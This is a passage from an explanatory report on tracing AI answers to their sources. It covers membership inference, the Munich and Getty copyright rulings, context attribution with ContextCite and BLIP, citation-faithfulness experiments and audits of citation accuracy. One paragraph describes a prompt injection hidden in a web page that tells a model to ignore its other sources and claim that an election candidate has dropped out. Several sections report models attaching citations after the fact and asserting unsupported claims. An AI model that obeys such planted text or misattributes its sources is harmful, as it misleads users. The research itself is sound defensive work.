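The effect is clear on average but too small and variable to identify most documents. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of non-members, the test detected 3.8% of members. A refined score that allows for the noise in each document's own probabilities detected 8.8%. Setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised these figures to 16.5% and 31.4%. Short, formulaic posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange were the easiest to detect. With these separate thresholds, the original test detected 52% of them but only 5.5% of the scientific papers.

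A 1% false-alarm rate can be too high when few of the suspected documents were in the training data. If half of them were, 79% of the documents that the simpler score flags at that rate would be correctly flagged. If only one in 500 were, more than 99% of the flagged documents would be wrongly flagged.

Repetition makes members much easier to detect. For scientific papers, the share detected rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight, though the groups with several copies had only about 100 pairs each. A document's effect also fades as training continues, and documents that the model saw early in this stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end. The later training that turns the model into a chat assistant left 89% of the average remaining effect.

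### Collections and their comparison groups

A publisher that suspects a developer used its archive can pool the evidence from many documents. The number of matched pairs needed depends on how closely the reference model resembles the model under test. The table gives the number needed for an 80% chance of detecting membership, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

| Reference model | AUC for one document | Matched pairs needed |
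|---|---|---|
| The same model before this stage of training | 0.603 | 87 |
| A model trained on the same data in a different order | 0.745 | 14 |
| The same training run without the inserted documents | 0.767 | 13 |

Without any reference model, the best method reached an AUC of only 0.566.

Thirteen documents is a low number, but it assumes that suitable non-members (documents not in the training data) are available. Banaei and colleagues found that even scientific papers they had never inserted became about 4.3% more likely per token, because the model had trained on other scientific papers. Training on a particular paper added only 2.3%. When they compared 13 papers with StackExchange posts, none of which were in the training data, the test wrongly identified the papers as members in over 99.9% of trials, and adding more papers would not have corrected the mistake.

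A newspaper might have suitable non-members if it kept articles it wrote but never published. It is much less likely to be able to obtain a good reference model for a commercial system. The developer's earlier models may have trained on the same archive, and the service may not provide token probabilities.

Even a correct membership result would not trace an answer to training data, because it shows whether a text was used in training, not how the text influenced a particular output. Attribution decay is one reason membership and influence can differ. Membership also doesn't predict memorisation well. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how easily their method detected a text and how easily the text could be extracted from the model.

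### The Munich lyrics case

In November 2025, two courts ruled differently on whether a model contains the works it was trained on, but they considered different evidence and arguments.

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for musical works, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. According to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025), a law firm's summary of the decision of 11 November, GEMA argued that the models had memorised the lyrics and that the chatbot reproduced large parts of them word for word in response to simple questions. The court largely agreed. According to another summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, it was convinced that the GPT-4 and GPT-4o models reproducibly contained the lyrics. The court treated both this memorisation and the copies in the chatbot's answers as reproductions under copyright law.

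Inferring memorisation from output is sound if the output is long and distinctive, and if the lyrics were not in the prompt or in a web page the system had just retrieved. The inference doesn't require knowing where in the weights the lyrics are or which website the developer got them from. But it doesn't show that the lyrics influenced any other answer.

According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body, the court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and outputs, disclose how extensively it had used them and what it had earned from them, and pay damages. The court rejected the claim that the chatbot had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. Those outputs named a source but got the text wrong, which illustrates why a model's own attribution is unreliable evidence of where its words came from.

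The decision is not final. OpenAI filed an appeal in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), and the summary of *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. The regional court chose not to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, but it pointed to a Hungarian case already before that court, C-250/25. *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* (Law360) reports that an adviser to the Court of Justice has since suggested that Google could be liable when responses from its Gemini models infringe copyright. This is probably the Hungarian case. The judges don't have to follow the adviser's opinion.

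### The Getty case

Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in England over the image generator Stable Diffusion. According to Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI*, Stability did not deny copying images from Getty's library for training, so Getty did not have to prove membership, which is hard to do from outside. But English copyright law required Getty to show that the copying had taken place in the United Kingdom. Stability's witnesses testified that all the training had run on servers abroad, and its limited records made it hard to reconstruct what had happened where. Getty dropped the claim.

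Getty also dropped its claim about the generator's outputs after Stability agreed to block the prompts at issue. This left the argument that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. On 4 November 2025, the High Court accepted that an intangible thing such as a model can be an "article" under the relevant law (Wilkins, 2025, *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*). But Mrs Justice Joanna Smith found that the model does not "store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)" (Castanet, *Stability AI largely wins UK court battle against Getty Images*).

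This is not a finding that generative models never memorise. The law firm Burges Salmon notes in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that Getty had not claimed that Stable Diffusion stored copies of its works, so the judge did not have to weigh evidence like that in the Munich case. A finding about one image generator also doesn't establish what a language model contains, since even language models trained on the same books can differ as much as Llama 3.1 and Pythia do.

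Getty did win a small part of its trademark claim because its watermark appeared in some generated images, though the judge could not determine that this was widespread. The watermarks are more informative evidence of training influence than the ruling's copyright reasoning, because a generator probably could not have learned to draw Getty's name across a picture without training on watermarked images. But thousands of those images have the same mark, so it shows the influence of the collection without identifying any particular photograph.

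Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy", writing in the National Archives' *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* that no court had considered the question for an AI model. The main issue is whether a model must store an actual copy to qualify. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* places the Court of Appeal hearing in November 2026, and Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still describes the appeal as current on 23 November.

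Cooper and colleagues argue that claims about memorisation are poorly suited to American class actions, in which a few authors sue on behalf of many. The members' claims must have enough in common, but a model may have memorised one book almost completely and another hardly at all. This objection is weaker against claims about copying books for training, which can be the same for every author whatever the model later memorised.

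### Disclosure and credit

Some laws now require developers to describe their training data. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, starting with new models in August 2025. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 2026, requires developers of generative systems to publish a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners and whether the data include copyrighted material.

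Such a summary, if it names a particular collection, can easily show that the collection was used in training, which membership tests struggle to do. An author could not tell from a general entry such as "publicly available web pages" whether her article was included. Even a complete list of training documents would not show which of them an answer came from.

Creative Commons, which publishes a widely used set of open licences, offered a more hopeful view in July 2026. In *Attribution in the Age of AI*, Hardinges and Bejan (2026) argue that AI systems can credit their sources "not perfectly, and not always", but well enough that developers shouldn't excuse missing credit as an inevitable result of the technology. They cite a study in which leading models with web search gave no attribution in more than 30% of responses. Since these models had access to search results, the missing attribution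 is at least partly due to how the systems were designed.

Their first reason for optimism is that systems increasingly retrieve documents before they answer. Anthropic's citation feature uses software to copy the quoted words from the document, while models from Pleias, a developer of small open models, generate the supporting quotation along with the answer. Generated quotations are more flexible, but the system can't guarantee that they match the source exactly.

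Hardinges and Bejan define attribution broadly, as connecting a work with the sources of data used to create it. Citations to retrieved text only partly fit this definition because they leave out the authors whose work the model was trained on. Requiring such citations is still reasonable, since they give the reader a page to check and its author some credit. But a developer could cite every page its system retrieves while keeping the training corpus secret.

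## Experiments on systems that answer from supplied documents

Even when the training corpus is secret, an experimenter can test whether an answer depended on a document supplied with the question by removing that document and asking again. There are usually only a few such documents, and the system's log can list them. Removing one leaves the model's weights unchanged, whereas retraining produces a new model with new random variation. With ten passages, an experimenter could try all 1,024 combinations.

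The random choice of tokens can still change an answer between runs. Experimenters largely avoid this with greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, tested this by running questions from three collections 50 times each on three models. On average, the most common wording appeared in 93% to 99% of runs, and the most common meaning in 97% to 99.8%. So if an answer changes after an experimenter removes a document, chance is unlikely to be the cause.

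### Random removals and a linear fit

Removing each supplied passage in turn measures its leave-one-out effect, but redundancy can hide the answer's dependence on a passage, as it can with training data. *ContextCite* instead removes random sets of "sources", its term for passages or sentences.

For each trial, the software keeps or drops every source with equal probability. It doesn't generate a new answer, but calculates the probability p that the model would give its original answer with the remaining sources. It converts p to a logit, log(p/(1 − p)), because probabilities can't go below 0 or above 1, while a straight line can. It then fits

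logit(p) ≈ b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_d v_d

where vᵢ is 1 if source i is present and 0 if it is absent. The weight wᵢ is the score of source i.

Suppose a small model cannot reliably give the Moon's diameter on its own and receives three passages. Passages 1 and 2 both give 3,475 kilometres, and passage 3 is the travel diary with the lorry. The model gives the original answer with a probability of 0.88 when it has passage 1, passage 2 or both, and 0.12 when it has neither. The diary makes no difference. The best fit to all eight combinations has b = −1 and weights of 2, 2 and 0.

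| Passages 1 and 2 | True probability | True logit | Logit from the fit | Probability from the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both present | 0.88 | 2 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Only one present | 0.88 | 2 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Both absent | 0.12 | −2 | −1 | 0.27 |

The leave-one-out effects of passages 1 and 2 are zero, but ContextCite gives each a score of 2 because some random removals take out both. Its linear fit can't represent the fact that either passage alone is enough, so it wrongly predicts that removing one will lower the probability from 0.95 to 0.73.

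This solution to redundancy works only when there are few copies. If twenty passages gave the diameter, random removal would take out all of them only about once in a million trials, and every score would probably be close to zero. ContextCite treats the absence of a high-scoring source as a sign that the model used knowledge from training, but here the model might have relied on the passages as a group. Removing all the documents is a simple way to check.

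Long contexts have more sources than there are trials. One example in the paper is an answer about the weather in Antarctica, for which the context had 98 sentences and the software tried only 32 random removals. Infinitely many sets of weights would fit 32 results perfectly. ContextCite therefore uses LASSO, a method that minimises

(sum of squared errors) + λ (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_d|)

The second term penalises large weights and sets most of them to exactly zero. This makes sense if only a few sentences matter. In the paper's tests on summaries and factual questions, usually only a few sentences changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. In the Antarctica example, two sentences had most of the effect, and their combined effect on the logit was close to the sum of their separate effects.

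The tests covered two small models and up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. With 32 removals, ContextCite found influential sources at least as well as the simpler methods. One of these methods ranks sources by attention, the weight a model places on each earlier token as it writes. This worked almost as well as ContextCite for Llama-3-8B but poorly for Phi-3-mini, so it isn't a dependable substitute for removing text. ContextCite requires the probability of every token in the original answer, which not every commercial service provides.

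### A small part of the text that gives the same answer

Lin and colleagues' system, BLIP, looks for a small part of the supplied text that is enough for the model to give the same answer. It works with any model because it compares answers. If the wording differs, another language model judges whether the two answers mean the same thing.

Lin and colleagues work with journalists who are building a database of police violence in California. A typical task is to search a 35-page document for the names of officers who used force, and there are more than 3,500 such cases. A journalist who has to check each answer would rather read a few sentences than the whole document.

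BLIP first divides the document into 20 blocks and ranks them by their similarity to the question and the answer. It gives the model the top block, then the top two, and so on until the model produces the original answer. If about eight blocks aren't enough, it switches to a halving search. It then tries deleting sentences, starting from the end, and keeps each deletion that leaves the answer unchanged. After a successful deletion, it can try deleting two sentences at once, then four, then eight. It repeats this until deleting any single remaining sentence would change the answer, a result Lin and colleagues call minimal.

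Deleting one sentence at a time from the full text of research papers averaging about 9,000 tokens took more than two hours and cost over 100 times as much as answering the question. BLIP took about eight seconds and cost 1.3 times as much as answering, and the text it kept averaged 3.3% of the paper. When the same models were asked to list the sentences behind an answer, the sentences they chose reproduced the answer in 53% to 74% of cases. BLIP's text always reproduces the answer because BLIP accepts only text that has passed this test.

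A minimal subset can still contain a smaller one that gives the same answer. Suppose the first sentence of a four-sentence text gives the answer by itself, and so do the first three together, but no other selection does except the full text. BLIP can delete the fourth sentence but must then stop, because deleting any one of the remaining three changes the answer. In the tests, for at least 96% of tasks on each dataset, single deletions led to a subset that contained no smaller one that gave the answer.

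An answer can have several minimal subsets. In the police records, an officer's name may appear in the internal affairs report, the court hearing and the incident summary, and any one of these could be enough. The subset BLIP finds depends on how it ranks the blocks and the order in which it deletes them, so the result doesn't show which passage the model used when it had the full text. In the Moon example, leave-one-out would give both passages a score of zero and ContextCite would give them equal scores, while BLIP would return only one.

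Some subsets reproduce an answer without supporting it. Suppose the question is when a scientific paper was published. The date on the first page supports the answer, but the paper's reference list may contain another work from the same year. If the model receives only that reference, it may give the right year for the wrong reason. Lin and colleagues rely on a person to reject such evidence, and BLIP can search for alternatives. Finding up to five subsets raised the cost from about 1.3 times to 1.8 times the cost of the original question.

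BLIP is also less useful for questions about a whole document. If the model has to average the numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the number 3 alone gives the same result. For a fact that the model knows well, the minimal subset could be empty. An empty subset would show that the model could answer without the documents, but not that it ignored them when they were there.

The best evidence for BLIP comes from questions about tables, where Lin and colleagues knew which rows contained the answer. BLIP found exactly those rows for 96% to 100% of the questions. In a small study, eight people rated the usefulness of the evidence BLIP selected at 4.75 out of 5, compared with 3.1 for passages chosen by similarity. The lower ratings often came from evidence that left out context a person needed. One extract mentioned an "involved officer" but didn't make clear whether he had used force.

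### Correct citations and faithful citations

These methods can help to test citations, which link a statement to a particular document. Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited document supports the statement. A faithful citation must also refer to a retrieved document that had a causal effect on the statement. Post-rationalisation is the failure in which the model produces a statement from its trained weights and then looks for a document that seems to fit.

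Under this definition, a citation to a misread document can never be faithful. In the earlier example of the mistaken conversion from miles, the file doesn't support the answer, even though citing it would correctly identify where the error came from. The causal condition alone is therefore more useful for tracing an answer.

The causal condition is hard to test for well-known facts. Removing the document that names Berlin as Germany's capital may not change the answer, even if the model used that document, because the model also learned the fact in training.

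Wallat and colleagues propose two other checks. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or get it from somewhere else. If someone adds irrelevant material and the answer stays the same, the citation should stay the same too. A citation can pass both checks and still be unfaithful, but failing either one is evidence of a problem.

They applied the second check to Command R+, a model with 104 billion weights that its developer trained to answer with citations. They took a short cited phrase from an answer, added it to another document and asked again. The model cited the altered document for the phrase in 12% of cases when that document was random, 57% when it was one the model had identified as relevant but not cited, and 55% when it was one the model had cited for something else. These rates count only answers in which the phrase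 reappeared, and they ran no comparison without the added phrase.

### Moving a citation with four words

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in 2026 with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 7 billion weights, and added the missing comparison. They used about 500 questions from each of four collections. For each question, they gave the model five passages of roughly 100 tokens each and told it to answer only from those passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation.

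One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited the first passage, from an article about him. The fourth passage summarized the plot of "Christmas with the Joker", an episode of a Batman cartoon, and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the end of this summary. When they asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, even though the article about Ledger was still there.

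They took the four consecutive words with the most letters from a sentence in the answer and added them to a passage that the model had not cited for that sentence. They then ran the model again, found the sentence most similar to the original, and checked whether it now cited the altered passage. They tried three kinds of passage. In the table, the first two columns of figures show how many percentage points the added words contributed to the citation rate. The last two show how often the answer cited the passage anywhere, with and without the added words.

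| Questions | Retrieved but uncited passage | Passage from another question | Passage already cited elsewhere, with added words | The same passage, without added words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0 | 10.8 | 84.1% | 100% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1 | 4.4 | 78.9% | 100% |
| HAGRID | 14.8 | 7.6 | 82.0% | 100% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9 | 2.1 | 89.6% | 100% |

The rates of about 80% to 90% are an artefact of how the experiment selected passages, not evidence of widespread post-rationalisation. It used passages that the model already cited for other sentences, so all of them were cited even without the added words. Adding the words lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points. When Khan and Bhuyan counted only citations for the sentence that supplied the words, the effect was 11 to 20 points, though only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

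For retrieved but uncited passages, the comparison rate is zero by design. Deleting the four words restores the exact original prompt, so under greedy decoding the model repeats its original answer, which didn't cite the passage for that sentence. For passages from other questions, Khan and Bhuyan had to measure the rate. Without the added words, the models they tested cited only 17 of 7,625 such passages in total.

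Wallat and colleagues' 55% may not be the same kind of artefact, because they describe counting citations for the selected phrase. But without a comparison run, it is impossible to know how much of the 55% or the 57% the added phrase caused. Khan and Bhuyan also found the four words in 60% to 74% of answers when nobody had added them to a passage, so finding them in an answer doesn't show that the model took them from the altered document. The models and the ways of counting differ too much to conclude that Qwen cites more faithfully than Command R+.

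Khan and Bhuyan's figure of one unfaithful citation in seven is slightly high. Pooling the three Wikipedia-based sets gives 145 of 1,123, which is closer to one in eight. More importantly, this rate measures how often a planted phrase moved a citation, not how often ordinary citations are unfaithful. Even the original citation of the article about Ledger could have been a post-rationalisation. Alternatively, the model could have read the name in that article and been misled by the cartoon only when choosing a citation.

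Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable interpretation, that the model may simply be following the instruction to answer from the passages, since the altered passage now contains some of the claim's words. They haven't checked a sample by hand. This explanation is weak in the Ledger example because the added fragment stops before saying whom he plays. In other cases, the uncited passage might have supported the claim even before the change, especially on NQ, where all five passages came from the same document for 37% of the questions. The passages from other questions are better evidence because they would rarely support the claim, and with them the effect was smaller but still present on all four sets. Khan and Bhuyan always added the words at the end of a passage, so the position of the words may also have contributed.

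### Rewarding correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan then tested whether training a model to answer correctly also makes its citations more faithful. They used three existing models, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, which had been trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning. The training rewarded final answers that matched a reference answer, and R-Search's training also rewarded steps in its searches. All three started from the same weights as the model in the table, so any differences from that model must come from the additional training.

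None of the three had clearly more faithful citations. For uncited passages, Search-R1's rate differed from the original model's by −1.2 to +4.3 points, depending on the question set, and ReSearch's by −1.6 to +0.8. R-Search was worse on all four sets, but the difference was statistically clear only on RAGTruth, where it was 3 points. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 7 points, such as a fall in the NQ rate from 14% to 7%, but could easily have missed a fall from 14% to 11%.

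This result is unsurprising, because the rewards never depended on whether a sentence cited the right passage. It applies only to answers from a fixed set of passages, since Khan and Bhuyan turned off the models' searching to give them all the same evidence. The experiment also can't separate the effects of reinforcement learning from those of further training on retrieval tasks in general, because it didn't include a model trained on the same data by another method.

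Khan and Bhuyan propose adding the planting test to the reward, so that a model loses points when its citation follows the planted words. This might help, but it could also teach the model to ignore stray phrases at the ends of passages while still choosing citations after the fact. A developer would need a different test to tell whether the training had worked.

### Inside a model that cites

*How Do LLMs Cite?* studied how citations arise from the calculations inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model. The model answered short factual questions, each with either a relevant document or an irrelevant one of the same form. For example, the relevant document for "What is the capital of Uganda?" was the sentence "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The prompt told the model to cite the document when using it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

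The study used activation patching. Activations are the numbers that a model calculates for each token as it processes text. The experimenters ran the model once with each document, then copied selected activations from one run into the other. They measured how this changed

D = log(probability of an opening bracket / probability of a full stop)

immediately after the answer. An opening bracket begins a citation, while a full stop ends the sentence without one. The score for a patch is

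score = (D_patched − D_irrelevant) / (D_relevant − D_irrelevant)

Suppose D is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the irrelevant one. If copying a component's activations from the relevant run into the irrelevant run raises D from −2 to 1, the patch restores 3 of the 6 points of difference, a score of 0.5.

Language models like Llama process text in layers, in which attention heads move information between tokens and a component called an MLP transforms the information at each token. The study found no single component that controls whether the model cites. An MLP in the first layer had an effect at the word "Uganda" in the document, and the model then seems to pass information from there to the same word in the question. Copying the activations at this second "Uganda" was enough to restore or break the citation behaviour, even though the question was worded the same in both runs. These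 activations apparently record that the name also occurs in the document.

Many attention heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 also contributed. Replacing the output of one head in layer 15 with its output from the irrelevant run removed more than 60% of the tendency to cite. In the opposite direction, a typical component restored only 10% to 30% of it. Citing therefore seems to require several conditions at once, and restoring one is rarely enough. Later components then raise the probability of the opening bracket.

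The activations at the answer itself, "Kampala", weren't among the most decisive for the citation, although one would expect them to be especially important if the model cited the document because it had taken the answer from it. The study suggests that the model may choose citations by a shortcut, such as matching names, that runs alongside the process producing the answer. Such a shortcut could also explain why a few words about Heath Ledger attract a citation, although that experiment used a different model.

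The evidence for name matching is suggestive, but the relevant document both mentions Uganda and gives its capital, while an irrelevant document does neither, so the comparison can't separate matching the name from finding the answer. A sentence such as "Coffee is the main export of Uganda" would be a better test, because it has the right name but not the answer. The experimenters also didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say how much that process overlaps with citing. Patching identifies which components matter, but not the paths information takes between them.

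Changing the strength of the components confirmed that they affect citations. Strengthening the important ones by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and barely affected the answers. Weakening components removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. On 6,808 harder questions with several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%, a large relative improvement but still very poor. The components seem to have much more control over how readily the model cites than over which documents it cites.

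### When a document contradicts the training data

When a document agrees with what a model learned in training, an experimenter can change the document so that the two disagree, as Wallat and colleagues did in their first check.

Suppose the teacher changes the Moon's diameter to 3,900 kilometres in every file that gives it. If the assistant now answers "3,900 kilometres", the new figure must have come from the files. If it still answers "3,475 kilometres", it almost certainly used its training, because that figure now appears in the files only in the story about the lorry. A citation to one of the altered files would then be incorrect as well as unfaithful. The assistant might also report the disagreement or refuse to answer.

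Changing every copy can therefore reveal more than removing one document, after which an unchanged answer could mean that the assistant used either its training or another file. But the teacher must also change figures from which the assistant could calculate the diameter, such as the radius or the distance in miles.

The result may not apply to the original files. A model may accept a plausible false figure but reject an absurd one, such as 39 kilometres, and answer from its training instead, even though it may have read the correct figure in the original file. The experimenter should therefore try several false figures and include facts that the model is unlikely to know, such as the date of the school's observatory visit. Instructions also matter, because an assistant allowed to correct its sources should behave differently from one that must follow them.

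Documents can also disagree with a model's training data outside experiments, for instance when a new document reports something discovered after the model was trained. If the answer follows the document, that is strong evidence that the model used it. Wallat and colleagues treat research on such conflicts as a separate field because it studies where whole answers come from rather than whether their citations are faithful.

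Attackers can exploit a model's tendency to follow supplied text, for example by hiding an instruction in a web page to ignore everything else and say that a candidate has dropped out of an election. In tests with two kinds of planted instructions, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time. This is a good test of the method because the experimenters knew what caused the unwanted answer. But it doesn't measure how often a model follows a document that contradicts its training, and an instruction may affect a model differently from a false fact.

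### What a full log leaves out

If a log includes the passages that the search rejected, an experimenter can add one of them, such as the passage ranked eleventh, to the context and see whether the answer changes.

The log would not show why the passage ranked eleventh. The developer can delete a sentence from the passage, calculate a new embedding and see whether the passage's score rises. This shows which words affected the ranking, but not why the embedding model scores them as less relevant to the question. That depends on the embedding model's training data, and tracing it poses the same problem as tracing a language model's answer when no documents are supplied.

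The language model's training also affects what it does with the passages. Khan and Bhuyan gave four models the same prompts and passages. On the QAMPARI questions, Qwen2.5-7B replied "I don't know" 37% of the time, Search-R1 52% and R-Search 33%. These differences must therefore come from the models' further training. Khan and Bhuyan suspect that Search-R1 would have searched again if it could, but they can't confirm this from their data. The comparison shows that training mattered but doesn't identify which training examples were responsible.

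Training can also influence which of several relevant passages a model uses and whether it writes "3,475 kilometres" or "about 3,500 kilometres". Removing a passage shows whether these choices depended on it. Explaining why the model chose one wording over the other would require the methods for tracing answers to training data, with the passages treated as part of the question.

Omissions are especially hard to trace because the answer contains no sentence to test. Suppose one of the teacher's files also says that the Moon isn't perfectly round, and the assistant leaves this out. The software could calculate the probability of the missing sentence with and without the file, but only after someone notices the omission. Even if the file made the sentence more likely, the model may have learned to leave out such details from thousands of short answers in its training data.

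## Checks of citations in deployed systems

Outsiders usually can't remove a passage from a commercial product's context or inspect its log, but they can open the sources it cites. Auditors of these products therefore test whether a cited source supports the claim, not whether the model relied on that source. They will mark a supporting citation as correct even if the model produced the claim from its trained weights and attached the source afterwards.

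### Grading one answer

Suppose the teacher asks her assistant to describe the Moon, and it answers: "The Moon is 3,475 kilometres across (file A). It is about a quarter as wide as the Earth, and its average distance from us is 384,400 kilometres (files B and C). It formed when a smaller planet struck the young Earth (file D). It is slowly moving away from us."

An auditor first splits the answer into five separate claims, counting two in the second sentence. For each claim, she then opens every cited file, looks for a relevant passage, and marks the support as full, partial or none.

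| Claim | Cited files | What the files contain | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is 3,475 kilometres across | A | The radius, 1,737.5 kilometres | Full |
| It is a quarter as wide as the Earth | B and C | Nothing about the Earth's width | None |
| It is 384,400 kilometres away | B and C | The distance, in B only | Full |
| It formed in a collision | D | One astronomer's opinion that a collision is likely | Partial |
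| It is moving away | None | | None |

Two of the five claims (40%) have full support. Of the four citations, those to files A and B fully support a claim, the one to D partly supports one, and the one to C supports none, so 50% of the citations are correct. If partial support counts as half, the figures are 2.5/5 = 50% for the claims and 2.5/4 = 62.5% for the citations. If it counts in full, they are 60% and 75%.

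Auditors need both measures. If the assistant had written the same five claims but cited only file A, 100% of its citations would be correct, but only 20% of its claims would be supported. An assistant that cited all twenty files after every sentence could support most of its claims but include many useless citations. Neither measure tests whether a claim is true. The Moon is about a quarter as wide as the Earth, for example, but the cited files don't support that claim.

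Many audits instead report the share of answers with at least one problem, and this answer would count as a failure. This share rises with answer length. If each claim independently had a 10% chance of failing, 41% of five-claim answers (1 − 0.9⁵) and 65% of ten-claim answers would contain a failure. A system with a 40% failure rate per answer can therefore be much more reliable than one with a 40% failure rate per claim.

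Some sources are behind a paywall, and auditors have to decide how to count them. *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), which covers life-cycle assessment, the study of products' environmental effects, had experts sort citations into four groups: correct and relevant, non-existent, irrelevant, and impossible to access. The score for each answer is

h = x / N

where x is the number of correct citations and N is the number of citations in the answer. The paper calls this a "hallucination score", although a score of 1 is the best possible. Its explanation also refers to dividing by the verifiable citations only, which would give a different result. For an answer with ten citations, of which six are correct and two inaccessible, the score is 60% by the formula and 75% by the explanation.

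Grading by hand is slow, so some researchers automate it. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a system that splits medical answers into single facts and checks each one against its source. Automation makes it practical to check far more claims, but someone still has to compare a sample of the system's grades with human experts' grades.

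### Types of citation failure

A model without access to documents can produce a convincing reference, with authors and a journal, to a paper that doesn't exist. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* tested how often chatbots do this in neurocritical care. The models had no retrieval, so the paper describes its results as a baseline that does not reflect optimised products.

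A real source may also fail to support the claim, as with file C. *Prompt matters*, a study of chatbot answers about a urological condition, distinguishes this from a less obvious fault, in which the chatbot names one source but links to another that contains the information. The reader can then verify the claim, but the chatbot has credited the wrong work.

A source that supports an answer may still be out of date. An old astronomy file that gives Saturn 62 moons would fully support an answer with that number, although astronomers have since found many more. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health information, separates three questions: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for the user's purpose. A displayed citation often shows only that the source exists, and not always reliably.

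Finally, the system may never retrieve a relevant document, and the answer won't show that it is missing. Suppose the teacher's files discuss the Moon's phases in ten places, and the assistant finds four of them and cites each correctly. All its citations would pass, but its recall, the share of relevant passages it found, would be 40%.

| Failure | How to detect it | Does a fixed document set prevent it? |
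|---|---|---|
| Invented source | Look for the source | Yes, if the software accepts only citations to documents in the set |
| Real source without support | Read the cited passage | No |
| Supporting but outdated source | Compare it with newer sources | Only if someone keeps the set current |
| Relevant document not retrieved | Search the set independently | No, but the auditor can search the whole set |

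A news chatbot run by a group of European media organisations still has problems even though it answers only from a curated collection of the partners' articles and links to its sources. It received nearly 89,700 messages between July 2025 and October 2026, according to ChatEurope (2026). The team found it harder to make the model rely on the articles instead of its general knowledge than to connect the articles to the chatbot. The first model, chosen for speed, left out details from the articles, so the team switched to a slower and more capable one. Vague questions still make the chatbot more likely to use articles from a period the user didn't have in mind. These are the operator's own observations, not the results of an independent audit.

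A good collection can still improve answers greatly. In Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, researchers gave models relevant summaries of PolitiFact's fact-checking articles, and accuracy rose by an average of 233%. This is probably close to the best case, because a summary of a fact check can contain the verdict the model has to give, while a reporter working from court filings usually has no such summary.

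### Answers from uploaded files

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM on the kind of document search that journalists do. They collected 300 documents about the dispute over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They wrote five questions, ranging from the main arguments for a ban to details of particular court cases, and asked each one with 10, 100 and 300 documents available. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so it gave 10 answers, while Gemini and NotebookLM gave 15 each.

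One of the researchers then read all 40 answers sentence by sentence and marked hallucinations, which in this study were mostly statements that the documents didn't support. The tests took place in July and August 2025.

Twelve of the 40 answers contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 13% for NotebookLM (2 of 15) and 40% for both ChatGPT (4 of 10) and Gemini (6 of 15). The paper's results section swaps the total numbers of answers for ChatGPT and Gemini, but its other figures fit the counts given here.

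These samples are too small for a confident ranking. Two failures in 15 answers are compatible with a true failure rate from about 2% to 40%. If all three tools were equally reliable, NotebookLM would do at least this well by chance about 7% of the time. Hagar and colleagues attribute its lower failure rate to retrieval with explicit citations. This is plausible, but ChatGPT also retrieved passages, and the tools used different models. Hagar and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment can't separate these causes and that their figures are not precise error rates.

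The tools seldom invented names or numbers, though a few answers contained made-up quotations. More often, they confidently described a document in a way its text didn't support, for instance as meant for legal practitioners. They also presented opinions as facts, such as a senator's view, expressed at a hearing, that TikTok was dangerous. The claim about the Moon's origin in the graded example has the same fault. A reader who checks only names and figures would miss it, and so would an automated checker that looks only for the claim's words in the cited passage.

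In one of the more serious errors, ChatGPT described a possible ban as American lawmakers' response in kind to Chinese policy, a claim that did not appear in the cited document.

Google says that NotebookLM gives no answer when the sources don't contain one, but independent tests found exceptions. *Annotating References to Mythological Entities in French Literature* (2024) reports that the tool could reply that it had found no relevant passage, but began to make up examples after a few similar questions. By December 2024 it made up examples less often, but tended to miss relevant passages instead. A student who asks for every reference to Orpheus in a novel may not notice either problem without reading the novel.

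Auditors could also test whether an answer depends on a cited uploaded file by deleting the file and asking again. They can't take down a cited page on the open web, and even if they could, the product might find a copy elsewhere.

### Legal and medical tools

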